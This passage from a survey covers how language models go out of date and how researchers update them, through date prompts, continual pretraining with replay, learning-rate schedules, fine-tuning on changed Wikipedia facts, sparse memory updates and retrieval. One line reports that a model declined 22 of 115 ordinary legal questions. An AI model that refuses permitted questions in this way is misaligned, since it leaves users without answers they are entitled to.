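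Llama-2-70B had an F1 of 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 when each question was scored against the year that fitted best. The second score is too generous, because a test question has about 17 different answers on average and only the closest one counts. The prompting and fine-tuning results are stronger evidence that the model contained newer facts than its answers reflected. Adding "as of year 2022" and five examples with answers from that year to the prompt raised the score for 2022 to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers raised it to 27.9 without a date in the prompt. The test questions came from other Wikipedia pages, so fine-tuning could not have taught the model their answers.

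How often this happens depends on the facts and the model. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 8,746 changes of office-holder. They excluded changes for which the model couldn't produce the newer name even with a date in the question. The model clearly preferred the old name without a date and the new name with one in only 4 to 10 percent of the remaining changes. Adding a date prefix recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of those cases.

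Current models can do much worse when one event changes many facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province certain old addresses belong to. At least 20, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, knew about the reform, meaning they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 percent of the addresses. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent date raised this to as much as 100 percent.

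The position of the date also matters. Many operators put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. When the models reasoned first and the question itself began with "as of" and the date, seven of eight never gave the old province alone. These tests used 80 addresses and one run per model.

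The plain questions also overstate the problem a little. They ask, for example, which province a commune in "Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province" is in, which encourages the model to answer with the old name. Adding a date to a question helps only if the model has learned the new answer. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the new province for all 29 old provinces that had disappeared, without any hint. But they gave the new name of a renamed commune only 40 and 65 percent of the time, respectively, even when the question mentioned the reform.

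### Amended laws

Outdated answers can harm people who act on them. In one question from *Asking For An Old Friend*, a German tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email. The objection had to be in writing with a signature until 1 January 2025, when the law changed to allow email. A model that applies the old rule would answer that the objection is invalid, and the tenant might give up a home they could legally have kept.

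The study has 115 questions of this kind, about German laws amended after the models' training ended. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, and legal experts checked them. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24 percent. Claude declined to answer 22 questions and ChatGPT declined none. Neither gave fully correct reasoning on any question. Many questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Scores below that suggest the models were applying the old rule, which leads to the opposite outcome.

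Web search raised the share of correct outcomes to 47 percent for ChatGPT and 63 percent for Claude. Giving the models only the versions of the law in force on the date in the question raised the share to between 83 and 87 percent, but their reasoning was still fully correct only about half the time.

The study also includes questions that depend on an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017, five months before a new law allowed this without a judge's approval. On 113 such questions, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome 50 percent of the time without documents and 47 percent with web search. With search, the three models tested on these questions did markedly worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour the current text of a law. A legal assistant therefore needs the version that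 applied on the date of the events, whether that is older or newer than the one the model learned.

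## Monthly updates on eleven years of web text

A model without documents to consult can learn of a change only by training on newer text, and a developer who wants it to stay current has to keep updating it for years. Most updating experiments so far were short. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues updated each model once, and Liška and colleagues stopped after twelve months. In TiC-LM, Li and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Washington, trained models of 1 and 3 billion weights on 114 monthly snapshots of the web in date order, from May 2013 to July 2024.

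The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a sample of the public web and is the best-known public source of pretraining text. In a 2024 workshop version of the study, Li and colleagues measured how out of date DataComp-LM, an existing family of open models, had become. For models trained on data from before 2023, perplexity on proper nouns was up to 45 percent higher on Wikipedia articles from 2024 than on older ones. Some of that difference may arise because the newer and older articles also cover different subjects.

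### Scoring the model after each month

After each monthly update, the model is a new row in the evaluation matrix. The columns come from four kinds of dated text:

- Web pages from each month's crawl that the team held back from training.
- Wikipedia passages, divided into those that changed between two snapshots and those that stayed the same. This test extends TemporalWiki, an earlier benchmark built from successive snapshots.
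- Answers on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes StackOverflow for programmers. The model reads a question and predicts the text of the answer that the asker accepted.
- The official documentation of successive releases of two programming libraries, NumPy and PyTorch.

Nearly all the scores are log perplexities relative to the reference model trained on data up to July 2024. A score of 0.05 means the model's perplexity is about 5 percent higher than the reference's.

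### Dividing 440 billion tokens

The team trained at two budgets, the larger of which was 440 billion tokens (the units of text a tokenizer produces). At that budget, the team used 110 billion tokens for the first month, May 2013. Dividing the other 330 billion equally among the remaining 113 months gives about 2.92 billion tokens a month.

Li and colleagues tested two replay rules. The first is the even split between the new month and all earlier months combined. The second gives each of the t months so far, including the new one, an equal share of 1/t. The amounts below are calculated from the budget.

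| Tokens of training | No replay | Half on new text | 1/t on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text in month 10 | 2.92 billion | 1.46 billion | 292 million |
| New text in month 100 | 2.92 billion | 1.46 billion | 29 million |
| New text over months 2 to 114 | 330 billion | 165 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Text from month 2, over the whole run | 2.92 billion | 7.75 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Text from month 114, over the whole run | 2.92 billion | 1.46 billion | 26 million |

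The 1/t rule strongly favours old text. By the end of the run, the model has trained about 490 times as much on text from the second month as on text from the last. In month 100, it trains on 29 million new tokens, about as many as in 200 novels, to represent a month of the entire web. Under the half-and-half rule, the second month still gets about five times as much training as the last, because the model keeps training on its pages for eleven years.

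A few billion well-chosen tokens a month may be enough to keep a model current. Öncel and colleagues compared updating three of their models on 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered web pages from up to 16 months with updating them on 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. Two of the models scored the same on news questions with either set, and the third scored 0.49 with the smaller set and 0.51 with the larger. Training one model on the smaller set seven times brought no further gain.

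### Learning rates for repeated updates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In ordinary pretraining it rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly along a cosine curve, which lets the model settle. A developer who updates every month has to decide what to do with the rate when new data arrives. Li and colleagues compared four answers:

- Cyclic cosine repeats the whole curve every month and returns to the same peak each time.
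- The autoregressive version also runs one curve a month, but it lowers the peak from month to month.
- Reciprocal square root lets the rate fall in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of steps and doesn't restart it.
- ScheduleFree is an optimizer that uses no declining schedule and takes an average of the weights from many steps as its result.

Returning to a high peak learning rate 113 times makes the model adapt strongly to each new month's text and overwrites more of what it learned before. Lowering the peak over time preserves more of the older knowledge, but the model then learns less from the newest crawl.

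Öncel and colleagues measured this exchange on individual answers to news questions. Both gains and losses of correct answers rose with the learning rate. Across 191 comparisons of a model before and after an update, the model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one it gained, and no setting brought large gains with almost no losses. The balance between gains and losses was best at peak learning rates between 1e-5 and 5e-5. At higher rates, the losses grew to match the gains.

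The best rate also depends on the goal. With Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, accuracy on news questions peaked near 3e-5 and collapsed at higher rates, while the average score on general tests was still rising at 3e-4, the highest rate tested. These results are for a single update, and a rate that works well once may do too much damage when a developer repeats the update every month for ten years.

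Replay affects which learning rate works best. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models with 6 million weights learned English and then Spanish. Without replay, a low rate during the Spanish training reduced the loss of English, with diminishing returns from lowering it further. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the same level of Spanish much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate normally causes. However, switching languages is a much more abrupt change than moving to a new month of web text, and the recipe that did best over Li and colleagues' long run still combined replay with a declining rate.

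### Replay on slow and fast subjects

Li and colleagues also tested two methods that restrain the model without showing it old text: elastic weight consolidation and a form of distillation called learning without forgetting. Replay worked better than either. In the workshop version, replay reduced the extra loss on earlier web crawls by as much as 60 percent compared with changes to the optimizer or the loss function. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on tweets, by contrast, replay from a small memory helped little.

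Replay prevented forgetting of general web text but hurt performance on subjects that change fast, such as StackOverflow answers and the PyTorch documentation. PyTorch became public in early 2017, so the crawls from 2013 to 2016 contain almost nothing about it, yet the replay rules give those crawls as large a share as the ones from 2023. Old pages about software can also be wrong because they recommend functions that later releases removed. A model trained on them every month keeps predicting the old code.

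The conflict is hard to avoid with a single replay share for all text. Someone asking about a historical event benefits from a model that retains older pages, while a programmer benefits from one that forgets many of them. A developer could replay less old text about software than about history, but would first have to sort the crawl by subject.

### What a long run of updates saves

Retraining from scratch is the usual alternative, so Li and colleagues also trained a series of new models, one for roughly every two years of the period, each on the data available by then. The series used a total of 1.16 trillion tokens. Continual training with replay and a declining learning rate performed nearly as well on held-out web text and used 440 billion tokens, a 2.6-fold reduction.

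How much that saving matters depends on how often a developer needs a current model. Someone who needs only one, at the end of the eleven years, could spend the same 440 billion tokens training a single model from scratch on all the data in mixed order. The advantage of the monthly updates is that they also produce a usable model every month. A model retrained every two years is about a year old on average, so it is easier to beat than one retrained every few months, though retraining that often would take far more than 1.16 trillion tokens.

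The models in this test also had far less training for their size than those that companies release. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 440 billion tokens gets about 150 tokens per weight, while Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Since Öncel and colleagues found that models with more training for their size mostly learned less from an update, the results may be too optimistic for released models.

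Li and colleagues' models are also base models, which only predict text. Before a company releases a chatbot, it trains the base model further to follow instructions. Öncel and colleagues tested whether an update still helps after this step. They gave updated and original versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same instruction training, and the updated versions kept their advantage on recent news. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers increased the advantage for OLMo2-7B and slightly reduced it for Llama. A company that updates its base model every month would have to repeat this training each time or find another way to transfer the update to the finished chatbot.

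The web text itself adds another uncertainty. Thomas and colleagues found that collections drawn from Common Crawl changed most abruptly in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage to pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in another. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the estimated share of machine-written text rose sharply in the two collections that extend past that date. The 114 months of TiC-LM include both events, so some of what looks like change in the world on the held-out web pages is change in what the crawler collected. A developer who trains on the same crawls has to deal with both kinds of change.

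### Choosing which old text to return to

The half-and-half and 1/t rules set the amount of replay in advance and draw old text at random. Li and colleagues called for adaptive replay, and two methods from 2026 provide it.

Thede and colleagues use their scores for what a model can still learn and what it has forgotten to choose between new and old texts for each training batch. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so every old text scores zero and the batch contains mostly new ones. As the model begins to forget, the share of old texts rises automatically. When a 12-billion-weight model learned from German text this way, old texts made up 24 percent of its training. It forgot about as little as a model trained with a fixed share of 32 percent and learned more German.

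The adaptive method's gain came from giving more replay to the kinds of text on which performance fell most without it. With a fixed replay share of 32 percent, performance still fell most on those kinds, and about 0.78 of the difference between vulnerable and stable kinds remained. The adaptive method reduced this fraction to 0.39.

In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) borrowed a schedule from flashcard programs, giving each text its own review interval, counted in training steps. Their method turns the model's perplexity on the text into a grade from 0 to 5. If the grade is always 4, the text returns after 1, 6, 15 and then 38 steps, because the interval grows by a factor of 2.5 from the third review on. Higher grades increase the factor, a 3 reduces it, and anything below 3 resets the interval to one step.

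Two small models were updated on sentences that had changed between two versions of Wikipedia. Both kinds of replay mixed in old text, which made up at most about a fifth of each batch. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions about the older version that were answered correctly.

| Update | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 50.2 |
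| New text only | 11.7 | 43.0 |
| Random replay | 25.2 | 46.2 |
| Flashcard schedule | 49.0 | 51.6 |

Always replaying the hardest texts, without a schedule, gave TinyLlama the best score on new questions, 38.8 percent, but only 27.4 percent on the old ones.

TinyLlama scored 13.1 percent on the new questions before any update and 11.7 percent on the old ones after training on new text alone, both below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Something other than missing knowledge must have lowered these scores, perhaps the way the model handles the question format. The lead over random replay is 5.4 points for the larger model, which is not much with 500 questions. The questions also come from the passages that replay kept showing the model, so they test how well it remembers those passages and little of what else it knew.

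Neither test measured results on fast-moving subjects, where a method of this kind could make things worse. Thede and colleagues treat any rise in loss on old text as forgetting. If a model has correctly learned that a PyTorch function no longer exists, its loss will rise on old pages that use the function, and the program will select those pages for more training. The flashcard schedule does the same when an outdated page becomes hard to predict. To avoid this, a system would need to identify the outdated pages, and it can't do that from perplexity alone.

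### Training in date order without replay

A model can also learn recent facts better if the developer does nothing to protect the old ones. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion weights on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, about 315 billion tokens a year, with no replay. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from 2020 to 2024 in random order, the usual method. Their test measures factual knowledge as well as prediction. It consists of 7,167 questions, each about a given year, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in 2024.

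The model trained in random order did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and fell to near chance on those from 2024, although its data included that year. The likely reason, as with Llama-2, whose answers fitted 2019 best, is that older facts appear in more of the crawls. Each saved version of the model trained in date order did best on the year before its training data ended, and the latest version did worse on older years. On general language tests, the date-order model trailed the random-order model for the first half of training but matched it by the end.

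The model trained in date order does better on facts from 2024 partly because it was also trained on a year of crawls from 2025, which contain many pages about 2024, while the other model's data stopped in 2024. The order still seems to matter, because the versions saved after earlier years show the same pattern, with a peak just before the end of their data.

Fabre and colleagues handled the learning rate differently from Li and colleagues. They kept it high through the whole run. At the end of each year, they copied the model and lowered the rate only for the copy, over 30,000 steps, then continued the main run from the original. This keeps the model ready to learn, but each cooldown takes about 126 billion tokens, equal to 40 percent of a year's training.

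They also found that the crawls vary in quality. When they finished training the 2021 version on text from 2024 instead of 2021, its score on general tests rose from 71.7 to 73.2 percent. Updates can therefore improve a model simply because later crawls are better, which is another reason not to assume that a rising score reflects fresher knowledge.

Recent training helped much less with obscure subjects. On questions about 2024, the latest version had an F1 of about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects but 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half. The team had already removed the 80 percent of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views.

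## Training models on facts that changed in Wikipedia

Wikipedia allows a direct test of whether a model has replaced an old fact with a new one, which a lower perplexity on new web pages does not show. Its publisher regularly releases full copies of the encyclopedia, so a program can compare two copies and list what editors added, changed or left alone. Researchers then train a model on the changes and ask it about facts from each group.

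### Tests from 2021 to 2023

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this test with news articles in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*. They divided facts into lasting ones, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, changed ones, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, and new ones. They then trained T5, a model with 737 million weights, on about 222,000 recent news articles, going through the articles four times. The share of sentences about lasting facts that the model completed correctly fell from 24.2 to 12.9 percent, while the share for changed facts rose from 1.6 to 10.2 percent.

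The team measures this tradeoff by dividing the points lost on lasting facts by the points gained on changed and new ones. Ordinary training scored 1.08, which they describe as roughly one lasting fact forgotten for each fact learned. But the points are percentages of very different totals. The 11.3 points lost on lasting facts equal about 1,970 of 17,474 sentences, while the 8.6 points gained on changed facts equal about 79 of 924.

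Freezing the original weights and training added ones worked better. The best version scored 20.3 percent on lasting facts and 12.7 percent on changed ones, though the model grows with each update. Replay, which did well in the monthly web experiments, did worst here, with 13.9 and 6.5 percent, probably because the old text repeats the old answers. Training repeatedly on the same articles also did harm. A model that trained eight times on a tenth of the articles forgot slightly more than one that trained four times on all of them, despite taking only a fifth as many steps.

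In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) updated GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, on only the Wikipedia text that differed between one month's copy and the next. This took about 2.5 hours a month, compared with 24 for the whole encyclopedia. The first update lowered perplexity on changed facts from 365 to 284, while training on the whole copy lowered it only to 360. But training on the differences raised perplexity on unchanged facts from 386 to 409. With the original weights frozen and adapters added, perplexity fell below its starting value on both, to 297 for changed facts and 340 for unchanged ones. The values are high because the test strings merely join a subject, a relation and an answer.

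A lower perplexity on the new answer doesn't show that the model would stop giving the old one. The "changed" group also includes facts that are new to the database and so don't replace an old answer.

In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether training replaces outdated facts with updated ones, using a benchmark called EvolvingQA. GPT-3.5 compared two monthly versions of a passage and wrote one question with an outdated and an updated answer. For example, an independent Alaska would have been the 16th largest country in the February 2023 text and the 17th in the March text. The team trained T5 on each month's changes from March to August 2023 and scored its responses against both answers. The table gives F1, out of 100, after the August update. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices.

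| Training | Outdated answers | Updated answers | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February model, no updates | 7.58 | 7.28 | 10.37 |
| All weights trained | 7.03 | 7.59 | 7.66 |
| Adapters added | 7.80 | 8.31 | 9.40 |
| LoRA | 7.87 | 8.42 | 9.33 |

A model that had replaced its old facts would score close to zero in the first column and much higher in the second. In a version of the test where the models chose between the two answers, they picked the outdated one more than half the time.

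Kim and colleagues trace this to small gradients. Gradients determine how far and in which direction training changes each weight. They were much smaller for passages with edited facts than for passages with new facts, and many were close to zero. The team thinks an edited passage is so similar to the version the model has already learned that training on it barely changes the weights. This might also explain why the models got almost no edited numbers and dates exactly right, since such an edit may change a single word.

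The first row of the table suggests a more basic problem, which is that the February model hardly knew the old facts. It scored about as well on the answers from August as on those it had trained on, so the experiment is a poor test of whether new facts replace old ones. Kim and colleagues also didn't check whether larger gradients would solve the problem. *EvoWiki* (2024) found a similar weakness in larger language models, which often gave outdated or wrong answers about changed facts, and reports that retrieval and further training work better together.

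### Four copies of Wikipedia from 2025 and 2026

A team led from UC Berkeley compared a much wider range of updates in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. They applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning switched off. The changes came from four copies of Wikipedia, dated 20 November 2025, 1 December 2025, 1 January 2026 and 1 February 2026, so each method updated the model three times.

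For each update, the team used 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. To check for forgetting, they also tested the model on 50 facts that stayed the same throughout the period and never appeared in the training questions. Each question consisted only of a subject and a relation, such as "São Paulo twinned administrative body", for which the expected answer was "Buenos Aires". The model answered each question eight times, and its score, which the study calls F1, was the share of answers that matched well enough.

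Its description doesn't state whether the 50 tested facts are among the 500 training facts. If they are not, training could not teach the model the 50 answers, and any gain would have to come from something more general, such as learning the expected form of an answer.

### How each method takes in a change

- **Prompt editing (GEPA and ACE).** The weights stay the same. In GEPA, a language model reviews mistakes, proposes changes to the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best on a sample of questions. ACE maintains a playbook, a list of notes, and adds or drops individual entries.
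- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on the 500 questions with their new answers, in a single pass of about 16 steps.
- **Self-distillation (SDFT).** The teacher is the model as it was after the previous update, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments on tweets.
- **Reinforcement learning (GRPO).** The model answers each question eight times, a program checks the answers against the new fact, and training makes the right ones more likely. A related method, SDPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers that the model wrote itself.
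- **Compressed context (Cartridges and In-place TTT).** For Cartridges, Qwen3-8B writes 8,192 exchanges about the Wikipedia articles. Training then condenses them into a block of numbers the size of 2,048 tokens, which the model loads before each question. In-place TTT adjusts a few layers while the model processes a text and resets them afterwards.

GRPO differs from fine-tuning in that the model never trains on the correct answer unless it produces that answer itself. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its influence on training is

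advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight answers) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that gives the new answer 5 percent of the time will produce it at least once in eight attempts on only about a third of questions. GRPO can therefore make a new answer more likely only if the model already gives it some of the time.

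### Gains on changed facts and losses on stable ones

GEPA did best on changed facts, with scores of 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third. Over the same period, its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. According to the team, GEPA wrote new facts directly into the prompt, and its edits damaged the stable ones because nothing rewarded it for protecting them. ACE showed the same pattern to a smaller degree.

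However, GEPA had an advantage over the other methods because it chose its prompts by their scores on validation questions about changed facts, and the study lists no separate test set.

Self-distillation lowered scores on stable facts the most, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO beat the original model on changed facts by 1.6 points on average and by 6.2 at the second update, the largest gain of any method that trains the weights. Its scores on stable facts did not fall as its scores on changed facts rose. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the original model.

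All these scores are low, and most of the differences are tiny. With 50 questions, GRPO's average gain is less than one question and its best gain is about three. GEPA loses three questions on stable facts. A score of 0.2 on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points, although comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise. Only self-distillation's drop on stable facts, about seven questions, is fairly large.

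Even that loss disappeared when the team cleaned up the test. Many of the changes in the first version were only editors reformatting an entry or reordering a list. This seems likely for questions like the one about São Paulo, since the city has many twins. The team made a cleaner version, TempWiki-Easy, by keeping only kinds of facts with a single checkable answer and having a language model discard cosmetic edits. They also gave partial credit in proportion to F1.

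On this version, self-distillation and SDPO kept their scores on stable facts roughly level with the original model's. Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation learned almost nothing about the changed facts but did no harm. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model. GRPO's score dipped at the second update, where it had made its largest gain in the first version. Because the team changed the facts and the scoring together, it isn't clear whether training on spurious edits had damaged the model's knowledge of stable facts or the stricter scoring had exaggerated the loss.

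The study justifies its stable set by wrongly stating that TemporalWiki tested only changed facts. Jang and colleagues also tested unchanged facts there, and found the same loss when they trained on the differences alone.

Another of the study's tests was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise. Here the order of the methods reversed, with self-distillation improving performance on future years and GRPO and GEPA reducing it. The team warns against treating the results as a ranking of methods.

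### Self-distillation with the new facts in the prompt

The Berkeley team changed self-distillation in a way that may explain its poor results on new facts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method as a kind of context distillation, in which the teacher has the new fact in its prompt and the student learns from that teacher on answers the student writes itself. The Berkeley teacher has no such prompt, and its answers predate the change.

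Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. Before training, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not answer any of the test questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with every detail correct, and the percentage correct on indirect questions, which require the model to use the facts without being asked for them directly. One such question is which countries needed international aid in 2025.

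| Update | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article supplied | 91 | 100 |

These scores are far higher than the Berkeley ones, but the task is easier. The facts were new, so the model had no old answer to replace. The training questions also contained about five times as much text as the articles, whereas the Berkeley models trained on each fact once. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure damage to general abilities in the disaster test. They measured it only when they taught the model skills, such as using software tools, and there self-distillation did less damage than fine-tuning.

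Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model uses information in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but better by four and seven points for models with 7 and 14 billion.

Fine-tuning may still teach a model more than self-distillation does. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared many variants and found that fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy on most new tasks but lost more on general tests. Most variants of self-distillation kept more general ability for the same amount learned. On tasks the paper calls contradictory, it mattered much more than elsewhere whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, and the student learned considerably more from the teacher's text than from its own. A student that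 still favors the old answer will rarely write the new one, which is also why GRPO struggles with unfamiliar facts.

### Twenty facts in a row

The Berkeley test does not clearly show what happens when fine-tuning succeeds in writing a new fact into the weights. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. Most of these facts contradict what the model already knew, as a changed fact does. One is that the metal Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C.

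O'Neill and colleagues trained much more aggressively than the Berkeley team. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights. For a single fact with all the weights trained, O'Neill and colleagues' figure is 3e-5 × 24 steps, or 7.2e-4. For supervised fine-tuning on 500 facts, the Berkeley team's figure is 1e-6 × 16 steps, or 1.6e-5, which is 45 times smaller. The Berkeley team chose a low rate because the model collapsed at a higher one, but the low rate may be the main reason their fine-tuned model learned so little.

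O'Neill and colleagues wrote each fact either as one statement repeated in two formats or as 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on all twenty facts, a model given the repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46 percent for a model given the varied examples. Distillation with the same varied prompts retained less, between 13 and 31 percent, even though the teacher model had the fact in its prompt.

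To find out what protects an older fact, they wrote one fact, then ten more, and varied the training for each part separately.

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages show how often the model answered correctly about the first fact. Writing that fact with more care did not protect it, but varying the later training raised retention by about 38 percentage points. A single careless update can therefore undo several careful ones. However, O'Neill and colleagues note that repeated statements also change the weights more, so varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less.

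The model partly retained the facts it had forgotten. When it could no longer answer any question about a fact, the correct statement still kept a median of 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. About 69 percent of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact, so the newer training seems to have displaced the old answers without erasing them.

Even the more successful training, which used varied examples, lowered the model's accuracy on 100 general questions from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after twenty facts. Most of the questions were in mathematics and other school subjects. The twenty facts contradict physics and common sense, which makes them harder to learn than an ordinary change such as a new football coach. But Wikipedia has thousands of changes a month, and losing this much accuracy after only twenty updates is a serious obstacle to updating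 a model's facts this way.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach limits the damage by changing very few weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, at Meta, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a table of about a million memory slots replaces part of one layer. For each token, the model looks up 32 slots with each of four different queries and combines what it finds. An update then works in three steps:

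1. Run the new text through the model and count how often it uses each slot.
2. Score the slots, so that those the new text uses often and ordinary text seldom uses come out on top.
3. Train only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leave every other weight alone.

The score is borrowed from search engines, which use the same idea to find the words that distinguish one document from others:

score = (slot's share of all lookups in the new text) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

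N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. A slot that gets 2 percent of the lookups and appears in 9 reference batches scores 0.02 × log(1,001/10) = 0.092. A slot that gets 5 percent of the lookups but appears in 900 batches scores 0.005. The second slot probably helps with grammar or other general tasks, and training it would affect almost everything the model writes.

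Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of unrelated factual questions. F1 on Natural Questions fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. Training every memory slot that the new text used, instead of a chosen subset, led to more forgetting.

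The percentages are relative to a low starting point, since the ordinary model's F1 on Natural Questions was only 0.14 in runs whose learning rates were too small to change anything. Lin and colleagues also picked the best training algorithm for each method, but they report that sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all methods used the same one.

Their test doesn't cover changed facts. The trivia had no older answers to replace, and a method that changes very few weights could leave an outdated answer in place. An experiment like Kim and colleagues', scoring the old and new answers separately, would show whether the model gives the new one more often.

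The method also needs a model with memory slots, which most models don't have. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced parts of three layers with memory tables and then had to train the tables on general conversations to restore the model's abilities. With sparse updates, the model then learned new facts faster than with ordinary fine-tuning and lost less of its ability to solve mathematics problems. The model has only half a billion weights, so it is unclear whether a much larger one would recover as easily from losing parts of its layers.

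## Retrieval compared with weight updates on events of 2024 and 2025

The experiments on changed Wikipedia facts mostly compared ways of training a model, but a developer also has to choose between training and retrieval. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tested both on the same dated facts, along with three methods of knowledge editing. It did not test reinforcement learning, which had brought small gains on the Wikipedia facts.

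### Dated facts and five kinds of question

The benchmark contains 513 facts from January 2024 to October 2025, extracted from Wikipedia using language models. They cover ten fields, including politics, sport, company leadership and natural disasters. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date. Seven of the facts are about who was the world's richest person: Elon Musk on 1 January 2024, then Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos, Arnault again, Musk from 8 June 2024, Larry Ellison on 10 September 2025, and Musk again the next day.

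There are five kinds of question:

- **History (111 questions).** The answer dates from before 2024, such as who was the richest person in March 2014 (Bill Gates).
- **One date (513).** A single fact gives the answer, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025 (Musk).
- **Several dates (218).** The model has to combine facts about one subject, for example to name everyone who was the richest person at some point in 2024.
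- **Several sources (59).** The model has to connect facts about different subjects. One question asks which company's rising share price cost Musk first place on 10 September 2025 (Oracle, which Ellison co-founded).
- **Common sense (817).** These come from TruthfulQA, an older multiple-choice test, and show whether an update harmed unrelated abilities.

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Liu and colleagues' overall score is the unweighted average of the five category scores, so the 59 questions on several sources count as much as the 817 on common sense. The category scores are more informative.

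### Editing, fine-tuning and retrieval on the same facts

The editing method ROME changes the weights of one layer that holds information about a fact's subject, just enough to make the subject produce the new answer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. WISE leaves the original weights alone, stores the edits in a separate copy of part of the model, and routes each question to either the original part or the copy.

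The team fine-tuned the model with LoRA for five passes over the training data. Plain retrieval gives the model the four stored facts most similar to the question. In a variant called ReAct, the model can search up to three times before answering.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Chronos is the team's own retrieval system.

| Method | History | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Common sense |
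|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 1.69 | 45.53 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 44.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 42.59 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 46.51 |
| LoRA | 35.14 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 10.17 | 40.27 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 16.95 | 45.41 |
| ReAct retrieval | 6.31 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 32.20 | 47.98 |
| Chronos | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 61.02 | 50.55 |

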